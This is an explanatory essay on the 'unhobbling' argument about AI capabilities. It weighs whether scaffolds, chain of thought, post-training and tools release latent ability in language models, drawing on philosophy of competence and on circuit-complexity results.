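# The unhobbling argument: does removing constraints release general ability in AI models?

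## The argument as made in 2024

Unhobbling is Leopold Aschenbrenner's word for fixing the default limitations that keep an AI model from using abilities it already has. Aschenbrenner, a former member of a safety team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, introduced the idea in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. The idea concerns language models, programs that learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing and can then answer questions, draft documents and write code.

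OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model at the time, did well in school exams but could not do most office jobs. Aschenbrenner thought it already had much of the intelligence those jobs require, but that the way people ran it limited what it could do. It answered immediately, had little information about the surrounding work and had few tools. He expected that removing those limits and using somewhat better models would produce something like an artificial colleague by 2027.

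If that diagnosis is right, changes that take little compute can make an existing model better at many things, and tests of the unmodified model understate its ability. If the changes instead supply something the model lacked, or tune it to one test, the same rise in score is much weaker evidence of general ability the model already had.

### Terms

A base model is the product of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training is all the training after pretraining. A common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Both stages change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

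Other aids are used only when someone runs the model. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Tools are programs it can call, such as a web browser or a calculator. The context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A scaffold is the software around the model. It consists of the prompts, tools and memory, and the loop that calls the model again with the results of its last step. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls such methods "inference-time enhancements", defined as techniques that improve performance without changing the underlying model. It defines a benchmark as a standardized test for comparing systems on a fixed set of tasks.

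### Three drivers of progress

Aschenbrenner traced the progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 to three sources, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The first was the computing power used for training, which had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a tripling. GPT-4 took some 3,000 to 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. The second was algorithmic efficiency, meaning better methods that produce an equally good base model with less computing. He estimated that this had also grown by half an order of magnitude a year. He called the product of the two effective compute. It had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027.

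The remaining driver was unhobbling, which he said was the hardest to quantify. He described it as "unlocking latent capabilities and giving them tools". These are different things, because the weights already support a latent capability, while a tool is something the model did not have before.

He compared GPT-4 to a smart high school student and blamed its shortcomings mostly on the conditions of use, writing that the "raw intelligence is (mostly) there". His reason, given in a footnote, was that a model can predict text well only by building rich internal representations, including models of how the world works. A base model uses these representations only to guess the next word of a random web page.

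As evidence he offered six kinds of unhobbling that had already happened.

| Aid | Figure Aschenbrenner gave | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A small model with it equals one over 100 times larger without it | Preferences of human raters |
| Chain of thought | Worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute | Math and reasoning problems |
| Scaffolding | GPT-3.5 with a simple scaffold beats GPT-4 without one | HumanEval, a set of coding problems |
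| | GPT-4 rises from about 2% to 14–23% with the scaffold of Devin, a coding agent | SWE-bench, real software engineering tasks |
| Tools | None; he mentioned web browsing and running code | |
| Context length | From 2,000 tokens (GPT-3) to over a million (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Size of the window |
| Later post-training of GPT-4 | About 50% to 72% | MATH, high school competition problems |
| | About 40% to about 50% | GPQA, PhD-level science questions |
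| | Nearly 100 Elo points (a rating borrowed from chess) | A public leaderboard of chatbots |

He added that a much smaller model with 100,000 tokens of relevant material in its context can outperform a larger one with only 4,000. He gave the example of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned to translate into Kalamang using a dictionary and grammar materials in its context window. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet.

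He also cited two broader estimates. A survey by the research group Epoch AI found that techniques like these were typically worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute on many benchmarks. The other estimate came from METR, an organization that evaluates models, and used tasks that require a model to act over several steps. The GPT-4 base model completed 5% of them, the version OpenAI first released completed 20%, and by 2024 the figure was nearly 40%. METR's results come closest to testing the argument directly, because the base model stayed the same throughout. But the rise from 20% to nearly 40% came from better post-training, tools and scaffolding combined, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

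The six examples also differ in whether they change the model's weights. RLHF and later post-training do, but a scaffold does not, so "the same model, better used" fairly describes only some of them.

### The steps still to come

Aschenbrenner thought models in 2024 were still badly hobbled. They had no long-term memory, could not operate a computer, and mostly answered with the first thing they produced. He saw three main steps toward fixing this.

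He called the first problem onboarding. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents, messages or code. Such an employee is of little use that day but quite useful a month later, after learning that background. A very long context window might let a company give a model the same background.

The most ambitious step Aschenbrenner described was using the "test-time compute overhang", his term for the unused room for models to do more computation while answering. GPT-4 could keep a chain of thought coherent for hundreds of tokens. He equated that with a few minutes of human work, assuming that a person's inner monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute. On the same scale, 100,000 tokens or more would be a working week, and millions would be months.

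Aschenbrenner estimated what the extra time might be worth using a ratio from the board game Hex. Jones found in 2021 that using about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play made up for one order of magnitude less in training. Going from hundreds of tokens to millions is four orders of magnitude. Four divided by 1.2 is about 3.3, which Aschenbrenner rounded down to three orders of magnitude of pretraining, or very roughly the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He presented this as an "if", and it depends on the large assumption that the Hex ratio carries over to language models. A Hex program has a search procedure that can use extra computation, and every game has a winner, but he acknowledged that GPT-4 went off course or got stuck after a while.

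His remedy was "perhaps" a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach the model to correct its errors, make plans and search among possible solutions. In a footnote to the same passage, however, he wrote that unlocking the ability "will require a new kind of training". The internet holds very few records of a person's complete reasoning over a month of work, so a model has had little chance to learn how such work goes.

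He thought using a computer was the most straightforward of the three steps. He expected that models that handle images as well as text would soon use ordinary software as a person does, joining video calls, reading shared documents and sending messages.

Together, these steps would yield "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, takes on a project and finishes it alone over several weeks. Such an agent would probably need a better base model than GPT-4, though possibly not a much better one. Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He also warned that the error bars were large and that unhobbling might stop at expert chatbots.

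### The argument in numbered form

The reasoning is spread over many pages and mixed with forecasts about computing power. Reduced to its steps, it comes to this:

1. Pretraining gives a model rich representations and a wide range of abilities. GPT-4's are already enough for a fair part of many people's jobs.
2. The ordinary way of running a model prevents it from applying those abilities.
3. Aids that often cost only a fraction of pretraining have raised scores a great deal.
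4. The gains show abilities that were already there, and those abilities are general.
5. The limits that remain are of the same kind, and fairly modest work will remove them.
6. Base models will meanwhile improve about as much again as they did between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Conclusion: by the end of 2027 there will be something like a drop-in remote worker.

Premise 4 interprets the measurements reported in premise 3. Aschenbrenner gives very little argument for this interpretation, yet premise 5 depends heavily on it. If each past gain had instead been a separate invention that helped with one sort of task, the record would still be impressive, but it would give no reason to expect the remaining obstacles to be overcome easily or all at once.

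Premise 4 claims both that an ability "was already there", which is about where the gain came from, and that it "is general", which is about how far the gain reaches. The most careful discussion of the second claim from 2024 is in *2024 letter* (2024), an essay by Zhengdong Wang, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Wang's main example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test that researchers treat as a measure of language understanding. A higher score may mean that a model understands language better, or only that it is better at answering short questions about medical procedure, farmland and moral philosophy. Researchers who keep choosing whatever raises the score can end up improving only the score, which is what Wang means by overfitting to an evaluation.

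People can conclude from a surprisingly high score either that the model is more capable than they thought or that the test is narrower. Chess is a precedent for the second conclusion, because researchers once wrongly believed that a machine would need general intelligence to play it well.

### Release, addition and fitting

Three readings of a gain are possible, and everyday cases separate them more easily than benchmarks do.

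Suppose a woman speaks fluent Portuguese, but everyone at her firm addresses her in English. When a visitor greets her in Portuguese, she replies at length. The greeting *released* an ability she already had, since one greeting is too little to teach a language. Similarly, it would be evidence of release in a model if a cue or brief training, insufficient to teach a skill, brought out that skill and related ones it didn't cover. Another sign would be that the unaided model already got the right answer occasionally over many attempts.

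A man with a calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers correctly because the calculator has *added* what he needed. Tampering with the calculator is one way to check this, since if it returns wrong products, he will too. An aid to a model might add information, computation or training. If it does, the gain should depend on the content of what the aid supplies, grow with the amount supplied, and not appear under any prompt that leaves it out.

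*Fitting* means tuning a system to particular tasks in a way that carries over poorly to others, like a learner driver who practises the examiner's usual route until she can pass but struggles in the next town. A gain is evidence of fitting if it shrinks on held-out tasks, which the developers didn't use while tuning the system, or disappears when the same setup is applied to another benchmark or model.

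Real gains often have more than one source. A scaffold that helps GPT-4 repair software may return error messages the model could not have predicted (addition), draw on programming knowledge from pretraining (release), and include instructions written by someone who had studied the benchmark (fitting). The Kalamang gain is also mixed, because the model used an existing ability to learn from dictionaries on a dictionary that was new to it.

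Aschenbrenner's forecast can hold even if an agent's skill was added rather than released. An employer has no reason to care which happened, provided that the skill is cheap and carries over from one job to the next, as a calculator does. The danger to the forecast is that the skill was fitted to particular tasks. His claim that the raw intelligence was mostly there is easier to weaken, because added skill is enough to count against it.

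### Objections in 2024 and the reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar distinction in *The Leopold Model* (2024). He did not think people should see the abilities as having been "inside you all along", but he gave a 90% chance that more scaffolding would help a lot. He was less sure that growth in computing would translate into abilities roughly as Aschenbrenner expected. He put the chance at about 50% and said this estimate was tentative. A prediction market he had set up put the chance of a drop-in worker by the end of 2027 at 33%.

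Other critics thought chatbots would be hard to turn into agents. Models with long context windows were already available, but some people who used them for programming had found them less helpful than expected. A model could read a lot of material and still lose track of what it was doing partway through its output. Aschenbrenner had conceded much of this, writing that long context mostly worked for reading tokens and not for producing them. These critics thought his proposal to let models run for millions of tokens while staying on task restated the problem without solving it.

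Trent Kannegieter, in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), objected to the aids one by one. He argued that internet access does not give a model the judgment to decide what to look up or which result to trust, and that a chain of thought helps only if the model picks the right intermediate questions and answers each correctly. He also rejected the comparison of models to a smart high school student, because the student can learn to drive and would not invent court cases for a legal brief. Finally, he noted that much of the case for future unhobbling relied on conditional phrases such as "could" and "seems possible".

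The effect sizes were also open to criticism. The table above mixes rater preferences, percentages on three benchmarks, a leaderboard rating and the size of a context window, which have no common scale and so cannot be added up. Aschenbrenner admitted this, but still judged the total to be at least roughly comparable to the gains from computing power and from algorithms. That may have been a reasonable guess, but putting it beside numbers for computing power made it look more like a measurement than it was.

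In the podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), Dwarkesh Patel asked why anyone should expect slow, deliberate reasoning to be easy to achieve, given that evolution took a long time to produce it and few animals have it. Pretraining could draw on trillions of tokens of web text, but Patel saw no comparable supply of data for following a video call or piecing together a project from a company's messages.

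Aschenbrenner answered that models had already learned most of what they needed in pretraining. A model that has learned good representations of the world does not have to learn reasoning from nothing. It needs a few extra habits, such as noticing a mistake and going back, starting with a plan, and criticizing a draft. He compared this to a driver who is on autopilot most of the time and starts to think deliberately at a confusing intersection. He said robotics had no such head start and had to begin with trial and error. He also described a slower route to agents, in which larger models simply make fewer mistakes at each step. He said the quicker route "won't be trivial" and guessed that it would take six months to three years.

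Later events soon supported his timing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that uses additional computation to reason before it answers, and in December it announced o3, which Wang ranked with the best people in the world at math and coding tasks. Within seven months, the objection that nobody knew how to make longer reasoning improve results was much weaker.

Aschenbrenner's reply changes the argument, though. If a model must learn habits of planning and self-correction through a new kind of training, those habits are additions, however small. In the interview he defended the view that a little added training can let a model use a great deal of ability it already has. This view is more plausible than the slogan about raw intelligence, but harder to test, because any gain from such training could come from the habits the model learned or from the existing abilities those habits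 helped it use.

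## What it means to have a capability that is not displayed

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability or have it without displaying it, and the score is the same either way. Proponents of the unhobbling argument need a way to tell these cases apart, because they claim that the weights contain a large amount of unused ability. Linguists and psychologists have long had the same problem when studying people and animals, and philosophers have recently adapted their answers to language models.

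An invented example makes those answers easier to compare. A language model is asked to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, such as 4,837 × 6,259. It gets 2 in 100 right when it has to reply in one step, 95 when it can write out the partial products first, and all 100 when it can use a calculator. Its developer then trains it on a million multiplication problems with their answers, after which it gets 95 in 100 right in one step, on pairs that were not among the million. Which of these results show that the original model could already multiply?

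### Competence and performance

The usual vocabulary for undisplayed capability comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. People make false starts and lose track of long sentences because their memory and attention are limited, not because they don't know the grammar. A sentence with clauses nested inside one another can defeat a listener who knows every rule in it. Chomsky called such a sentence grammatical but not "acceptable", his term for sentences that people understand at once, without pencil and paper. *Finitary Models of Language Users*, a chapter from the same period, similarly argues that a person's knowledge of arithmetic is more than the answers they give or are disposed to give.

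Written steps help the model as pencil and paper help a person. On Chomsky's view, the 95 correct answers are good evidence that the model had the competence, and the demand for an instant reply limited its performance. The answers aren't proof, because competence for Chomsky is the system of rules behind the behavior, and a score doesn't reveal which rules a model is following.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that researchers were too quick to conclude from a strange error that a machine lacked an ability. Infants drop their toys, probably because they control their hands poorly and not because they don't know that things fall. They stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in midair, which suggests that they do know. Testing an ability in a different way can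 also confirm that it is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax.

Firestone found examples of both kinds in machines. Image classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and some classifiers called an abstract pattern a crossword puzzle. People limited to the same labels agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. By contrast, nine networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same performed at or near chance, and Firestone could find no outside constraint that explained this.

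Another of Firestone's cases is harder to accept. Some networks labeled a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. Researchers then trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't help identify the object, and these networks relied on shape. Firestone took this to mean that such networks had been capable of using shape but hadn't needed to. But getting that result required a new training set, so the experiment shows that a network of this design can learn to use shape. If being able to learn something counts as being able to do it, there is very little that a network can't do.

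The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) develop this distinction for language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, so they don't have to say that a model knows anything. They describe several things that can hide competence, including tests that demand an extra skill. For example, asking a model which of two sentences is better English often makes its grammar look worse than comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. A network may also have two methods that interfere with each other. Small networks that learn clock arithmetic can contain a general method while memorized answers still spoil their results.

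The most important obstacle here is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf compare it to a student who can't solve a problem mentally but solves it immediately on paper, and they read the gains from chain of thought as signs of latent competence. That seems right about the method of multiplying, since the model was allowed to write out its steps but wasn't given the method. But each written step also gives the model another round of computation, and there are formal limits on what it can compute in a single pass through the network. The gain in the example therefore seems to come both from releasing a method the model already had and from adding computation.

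### A definition built on trying

Harding and Sharadin give a precise account of model abilities in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They start from an old idea about people, that someone is able to do a thing when they would do it if they tried. They think machine-learning researchers use a looser rule, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions. This rule counts some coincidental successes as abilities. For example, an appraiser who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries may only have memorized which vases are which. Similarly, GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

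Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. Given some way of testing for X, a model M is able to do X if and only if there is at least one set of background conditions, B, in which the following holds reliably across the test questions:

> If M's output is "best explained by its being directed at" doing X, then M succeeds in doing X.

Here, "the model" means only the mathematical function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next token. The prompt, the method of choosing tokens from those scores, and any other surrounding software are background conditions.

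The clause about explanation stands in for trying, and it doesn't require a model to want anything. Harding and Sharadin suggest a two-part test for it. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to X, and it should stay the same when the question changes in a way that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 will change its answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" won't. A model told to answer 57 to everything fails the first part. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 may also answer 57, but it fails the second part. Harding and Sharadin don't think behavior can always settle which explanation is best, and they expect that researchers will sometimes have to look inside the model.

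In the multiplication example, suppose the model's one-step answer is 30,191,783, which is right at both ends and wrong in the middle. The answer changes if one of the factors changes, but not if only the wording does. So the model is trying to multiply, and failing. That alone doesn't show that it can't multiply, because the definition requires only one set of conditions in which trying leads to success, and letting the model write out steps provides one. Harding and Sharadin similarly say that chain of thought doesn't affect whether a model tries, but makes success more likely when it does. On their account, putting solved examples in the prompt can get a model to try in the first place.

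The calculator is a harder case. It is software around the model, so on a literal reading it is another background condition and the model can multiply. The model also passes the test for trying, because its answer changes with the factors and not with the wording. But if the calculator gave wrong products, the model would repeat them, so the better explanation of its output is that it reports whatever the calculator returns. Harding and Sharadin exclude prompts that contain the answer for a similar reason. They also allow that sufficiently complex scaffolding creates a new model, in which case the ability to multiply belongs to the model and calculator together.

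They treat a model before and after fine-tuning as two different models. The model fine-tuned on a million multiplication problems can multiply in one step, but this doesn't settle whether the original model could. They add in a footnote that fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability if it takes very little computing compared with the original training.

Definitions based on trying face an objection from the 1960s that someone may be unable to try. Harding and Sharadin's example is a model whose safety training is so effective that no prompt gets it to attempt hate speech. It might succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can produce hate speech. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, offers a new account of why this objection is so powerful. A network with random weights raises a cruder version of the objection. It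 never tries to multiply, so it meets the condition that it succeeds whenever it tries, but only because there are no counterexamples. Harding and Sharadin would give such a result little weight, because they want more caution when a model tries to answer fewer questions. They also mention a possible fix, requiring some action leading to X that the model is reasonably likely to take.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a simpler classification. A capability is present if average performance across a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. It is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if only training can produce it.

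None of these works discusses the four-digit example, but their definitions give fairly clear results when applied to it.

| Account | In one step (2 right) | With written steps (95) | With a calculator (100) | After a million problems (95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomsky and Firestone | May be a limit on performance | Evidence of competence | No evidence about multiplying | Evidence that the model could learn |
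| Millière and Rathkopf | Too little computation to judge | Latent competence | Depends on what the test is for | Competent if the method is general |
| Harding and Sharadin | Tries and fails | Able | Reports a result | A new model is able |
| *The Master Key Hypothesis* | Not present with these prompts | Latent | Not covered | Absent before, unless steering could produce it |

The second column concerns the ability to multiply, and the last concerns the separate ability to multiply *in one step*. If the written steps show that the original model could multiply, then it learned from the million problems to multiply without writing out the steps.

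Whether the calculator is a fair aid depends on which ability is being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over a test of analogy in which models had to continue patterns of letters. The models did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet, and one group concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool for running code. That tool is a fair aid in a test of analogy, as glasses are for a short-sighted student, but in a test of counting it would do the work being tested. A calculator is likewise a fair aid in a test of whether a model can work out the total of an invoice.

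*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, measures this by defining three probabilities of success at a task. Testers supply no prerequisites (earlier results that the task depends on) for natural capability, correct ones for intrinsic capability, and false ones for resilience capability. In the invoice case, the product is a prerequisite. If a model fails unaided but succeeds when given the right product, it can handle invoices, and multiplication holds it back. If a wrong product makes its total wrong too, it was relying on the figure without checking it.

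### The triviality problem

Anyone who counts success under *some* conditions as ability has to say which conditions are allowed. If any amount of training is allowed, a network with random weights counts as able to multiply, translate and write software, because it would do all three after enough training. Harding and Sharadin accept that there is no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from its weights.

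Unlimited attempts cause the same problem. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores the question and picks every token at random. Given enough tries, it will produce any answer a language model could give. A simpler program that prints eight random digits has a one in 100 million chance of printing 30,274,783 on each attempt. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)ᵏ, which is about 95% when *k* is 300 million. Researchers often score models by pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. With a large enough *k*, the random program scores as well on this measure as the model with written steps.

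*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for a model's probability of solving a task on a limited computing budget. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, the task is practically out of reach. Above the higher one, the model solves it reliably. The random program is far below any sensible lower threshold. The model that gets 2 in 100 right in one step does about two million times better than chance, so it has learned something about multiplication, although easy pairs like 2,000 × 3,000 may account for much of that advantage.

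Training is harder to limit. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the compute needed for fine-tuning could measure how hard an ability is to elicit. But a million problems of 20 tokens each are only 20 million tokens, or two parts in a million for a model pretrained on 10 trillion. By that standard the training merely elicited one-step multiplication, yet a million examples might well teach a small skill from nothing. When a skill is narrow, using little compute compared with pretraining is weak evidence that the model already had the skill. Training a network of the same design with random weights on the same million problems would be more informative. If it did equally well, pretraining would not explain the gain.

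The number of examples needed to bring out an ability is a better guide to whether the model already had it than the compute used to train on them, which becomes a smaller fraction of the total as pretraining grows. Ten solved problems could hardly teach multiplication to a network that had learned nothing about numbers, and several experiments have measured how little training is enough to bring out an ability. But examples vary in how much they teach, since the bare answer to a multiplication problem may be only eight digits, while a single worked solution may set out the entire method.

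One way to judge whether a prompt or training released an ability or taught it is to check whether the information supplied could contain the method. An eight-digit number takes about 27 bits to write down, so training on a million such answers supplies up to 27 million bits, or a little over 3 megabytes. That is ample room for a description of long multiplication, which fits on one page. An instruction to show the working contains none of the method, so by this standard the prompt released an ability, while the training may have taught one. The standard is hard to apply outside arithmetic because nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify how to run a project. It also ignores the computation that written steps add without supplying outside information.

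*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over "capability slices", groups of test items that share relevant conditions. One failed item proves little, since the wording may be ambiguous or the scoring software may have misread the answer. For multiplication, one slice might be pairs of numbers with many carries, and another might be word problems. Suppose that training on one slice also improves performance on others it didn't cover. Either the model already had the wider ability or it has just learned a general method, and we can't tell which from the breadth of the improvement alone. If a few dozen examples had this effect, however, it would be hard to believe that the model had learned a general method from them, and the gain would suggest that training had released an existing ability.

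### Hidden ability in a small image model

Researchers can also look for a hidden ability inside a network. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* while the network was still learning. They trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to draw circles in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The model received numbers for color and size instead of a written prompt. The training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but none of small blue circles. The researchers defined a capability as the ability to change one property of a familiar kind of picture and so draw a kind the model had never seen.

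Researchers saved copies of the model throughout training and tried three ways of getting each copy to produce a picture of a small blue circle. The first was to use the ordinary prompt. The second was to add or subtract the component of the network's internal activity for a property such as blue. The third was to exaggerate the color in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). They checked the pictures with another network that had learned to recognize color and size.

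Before about 6,000 training steps, none of the methods worked. From then on, both unusual methods worked in all five runs. With the ordinary prompt, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps and the others failed. The adjustment alone could not have put the ability there, because the same adjustment did nothing for a copy of the network from slightly earlier in training, so the later copy must have contributed something of its own.

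The researchers also took the part of the finished model that processes the prompt and put it into copies from earlier in training. With this change, ordinary prompts began to produce small blue circles at about the same point in training as the unusual methods did. This suggests that later training mostly connected the prompt to an ability the model already had.

The result partly held up on photographs. The researchers used a collection of celebrity faces to test whether a model could produce women with hats, a combination it hadn't seen in training. When they adjusted the model's internal activity, accuracy rose at around 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts failed to produce the combination within 2 million steps.

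Park and colleagues hypothesize that generative models in general have hidden capabilities of this sort, though they acknowledge that most of their data is synthetic and their combinations of properties simple. Applying the hypothesis to language models calls for more caution, because the researchers knew exactly which ability they were looking for and which internal direction stood for blue, and nobody has such a direction for carrying out a month of office work. The hidden ability was also modest, since the model only had to combine a familiar color with a familiar size. The researchers cite the large gains that chain of thought brought on BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks, as a sign of hidden ability in language models, but those gains also came with extra computation. The experiment shows that a network can have an ability that ordinary prompts don't reach, but it doesn't measure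 how much ability of this kind a large language model has.

### Having an ability in general form

A model's ability can be very narrow. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that answers addition problems by looking up memorized sums in a giant table. They say this model isn't competent at addition because it can't handle new cases, whereas a model with a general method is competent even if no human adds that way.

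There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. A model that had only memorized its million training problems could answer a little over 1% of them, so 95% accuracy on new pairs rules out simple memorization. That accuracy doesn't show that the model can multiply five-digit numbers or decimals, or that it would use multiplication to answer a question about floor area. The version with written steps is more likely to handle longer numbers, since the school method works for any length, although longer calculations also allow more errors.

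Language models have often had the narrow form of a capability without the general one. Harding and Sharadin cite BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three shortcuts explained much of its success, including accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped.

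A narrow ability may be enough for a particular job. Harding and Sharadin point out that their appraiser could earn a living at an auction house that sold only vases he had memorized. They distinguish a generic ability from one specific to the setting where a model will work. An employer might be content with the specific kind until the work changed.

When a person does one task well, they can usually do related tasks too. Someone who can multiply four-digit numbers on paper can almost certainly check a restaurant bill. Inframethodology's blog post *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that one sophisticated performance by a machine doesn't indicate general competence. Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 to a smart high school student can lead readers to make the inference Brooks warns against. A student with GPT-4's exam results could very likely learn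 an office job, but only because of many other abilities that people with such results tend to have. For a model, each of those abilities needs its own evidence. Even a fully general ability to multiply, brought out by a single short prompt, would be almost no evidence of whether the same model could plan a week of work.

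## What written steps and repeated calls add in theory

In the multiplication example, written steps helped partly by giving the model more computation. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires, makes this precise. For some problems, it can prove that no choice of weights would let a network of fixed depth answer in one pass, though the proof usually depends on an unproved conjecture. If no such weights exist, a model of that kind can't have a latent ability to answer in one pass.

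### What one pass can compute

Nearly all language models are transformers, which send their input through a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a calculation that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers is the same for a long question as for a short one. Suppose a hundred numbered drawers each contain a slip with the number of the next drawer to open. Someone who opens all the drawers at once has every slip, but still has to follow them one by one to find where the trail ends.

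Theorists model this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Theorists study circuits of polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each class of problems in the table contains all the classes above it.

| Class | What it allows | A problem inside it |
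|---|---|---|
| AC0 | A fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates | Looking up one entry in a table |
| TC0 | The same, plus gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on | Multiplying or sorting numbers |
| NC1 | Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length | Tracking a machine with a fixed set of states |
| L | A step-by-step machine whose memory grows only with that logarithm | Finding a path along two-way streets |
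| NL | The same small memory, plus the freedom to guess | Finding a path along one-way streets |
| P | Computing time up to a fixed power of the input's length | Solving linear equations |

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, according to earlier proofs summarized in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). The proofs assume that the network computes with limited precision. The restriction applies even with ideal weights, so better training can't remove it.

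*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that TC0 includes multiplication, division and sorting, so the bound doesn't explain why a model would fail to multiply in one step. A transformer with suitable weights could do it, and a model that fails may be too small or may not have learned how. The bound proves that a transformer can't solve a problem in one step only when the problem is outside TC0.

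### Why written steps help

When a model writes a token and reads it back, all its layers run again with that token as part of the input, so the text carries results from one pass to the next. In 2023, Feng and colleagues used circuit theory to study this process on arithmetic expressions and systems of equations. According to *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024), they showed that a transformer of fixed depth can solve these problems with a chain of thought, but that no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve them directly as they grow, unless the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 are the same.

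Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how the number of steps affects what a transformer can do. If the number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little or nothing. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track any machine with a fixed set of states. If it grows with the square of the length, the model can find paths in a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. With any polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Ignoring constant factors, a 1,000-token input would allow about 10 steps in the logarithmic case, 1,000 in the linear case and a million in the quadratic case.

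In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* reports a related result from Li and colleagues (2024), who showed that a transformer with only two layers can reproduce any circuit of polynomial size if it writes polynomially many steps.

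A model can take intermediate steps without writing them down. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that feed their internal activity back through the same layers. These models can perform every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. So the extra power comes from the additional rounds, and text is only one way to link them.

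All these results show what a model could compute with the right weights. They don't show that pretraining finds those weights, or that a model told to think step by step will carry out the right procedure. A scaffold avoids part of this problem because its programmer can write the procedure as ordinary code.

### Finding a path one edge at a time

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) applies the same reasoning to scaffolds. Its central example is finding a path in a directed graph. The model only determines whether an edge runs from one given node to another. This is a lookup in a table of edges and lies in AC0, the smallest class above. The scaffold runs breadth-first search, exploring all the nodes one edge away from the start, then those two edges away, and so on. It keeps track of every node it has reached (the visited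 set) and the nodes it reached in the last round (the frontier).

An example graph has six nodes, A to F, and five edges: A→B, A→C, B→D, D→F and E→F. The task is to decide whether a path runs from A to F. In each round, the scaffold queries the model about every possible edge from a frontier node to an unvisited node.

| Round | Frontier | Questions to the model | Edges found | Visited set afterwards |
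|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | A→B, A→C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C | 6 | B→D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D | 2 | D→F | A, B, C, D, F |
| 4 | F | 1 | None | A, B, C, D, F |

After round 4 the frontier is empty and the search stops. F is in the visited set, so the answer is yes. E isn't, because its only edge points away from it, so there is no path from A to E. The model has answered 14 separate questions, none of which required any knowledge of paths.

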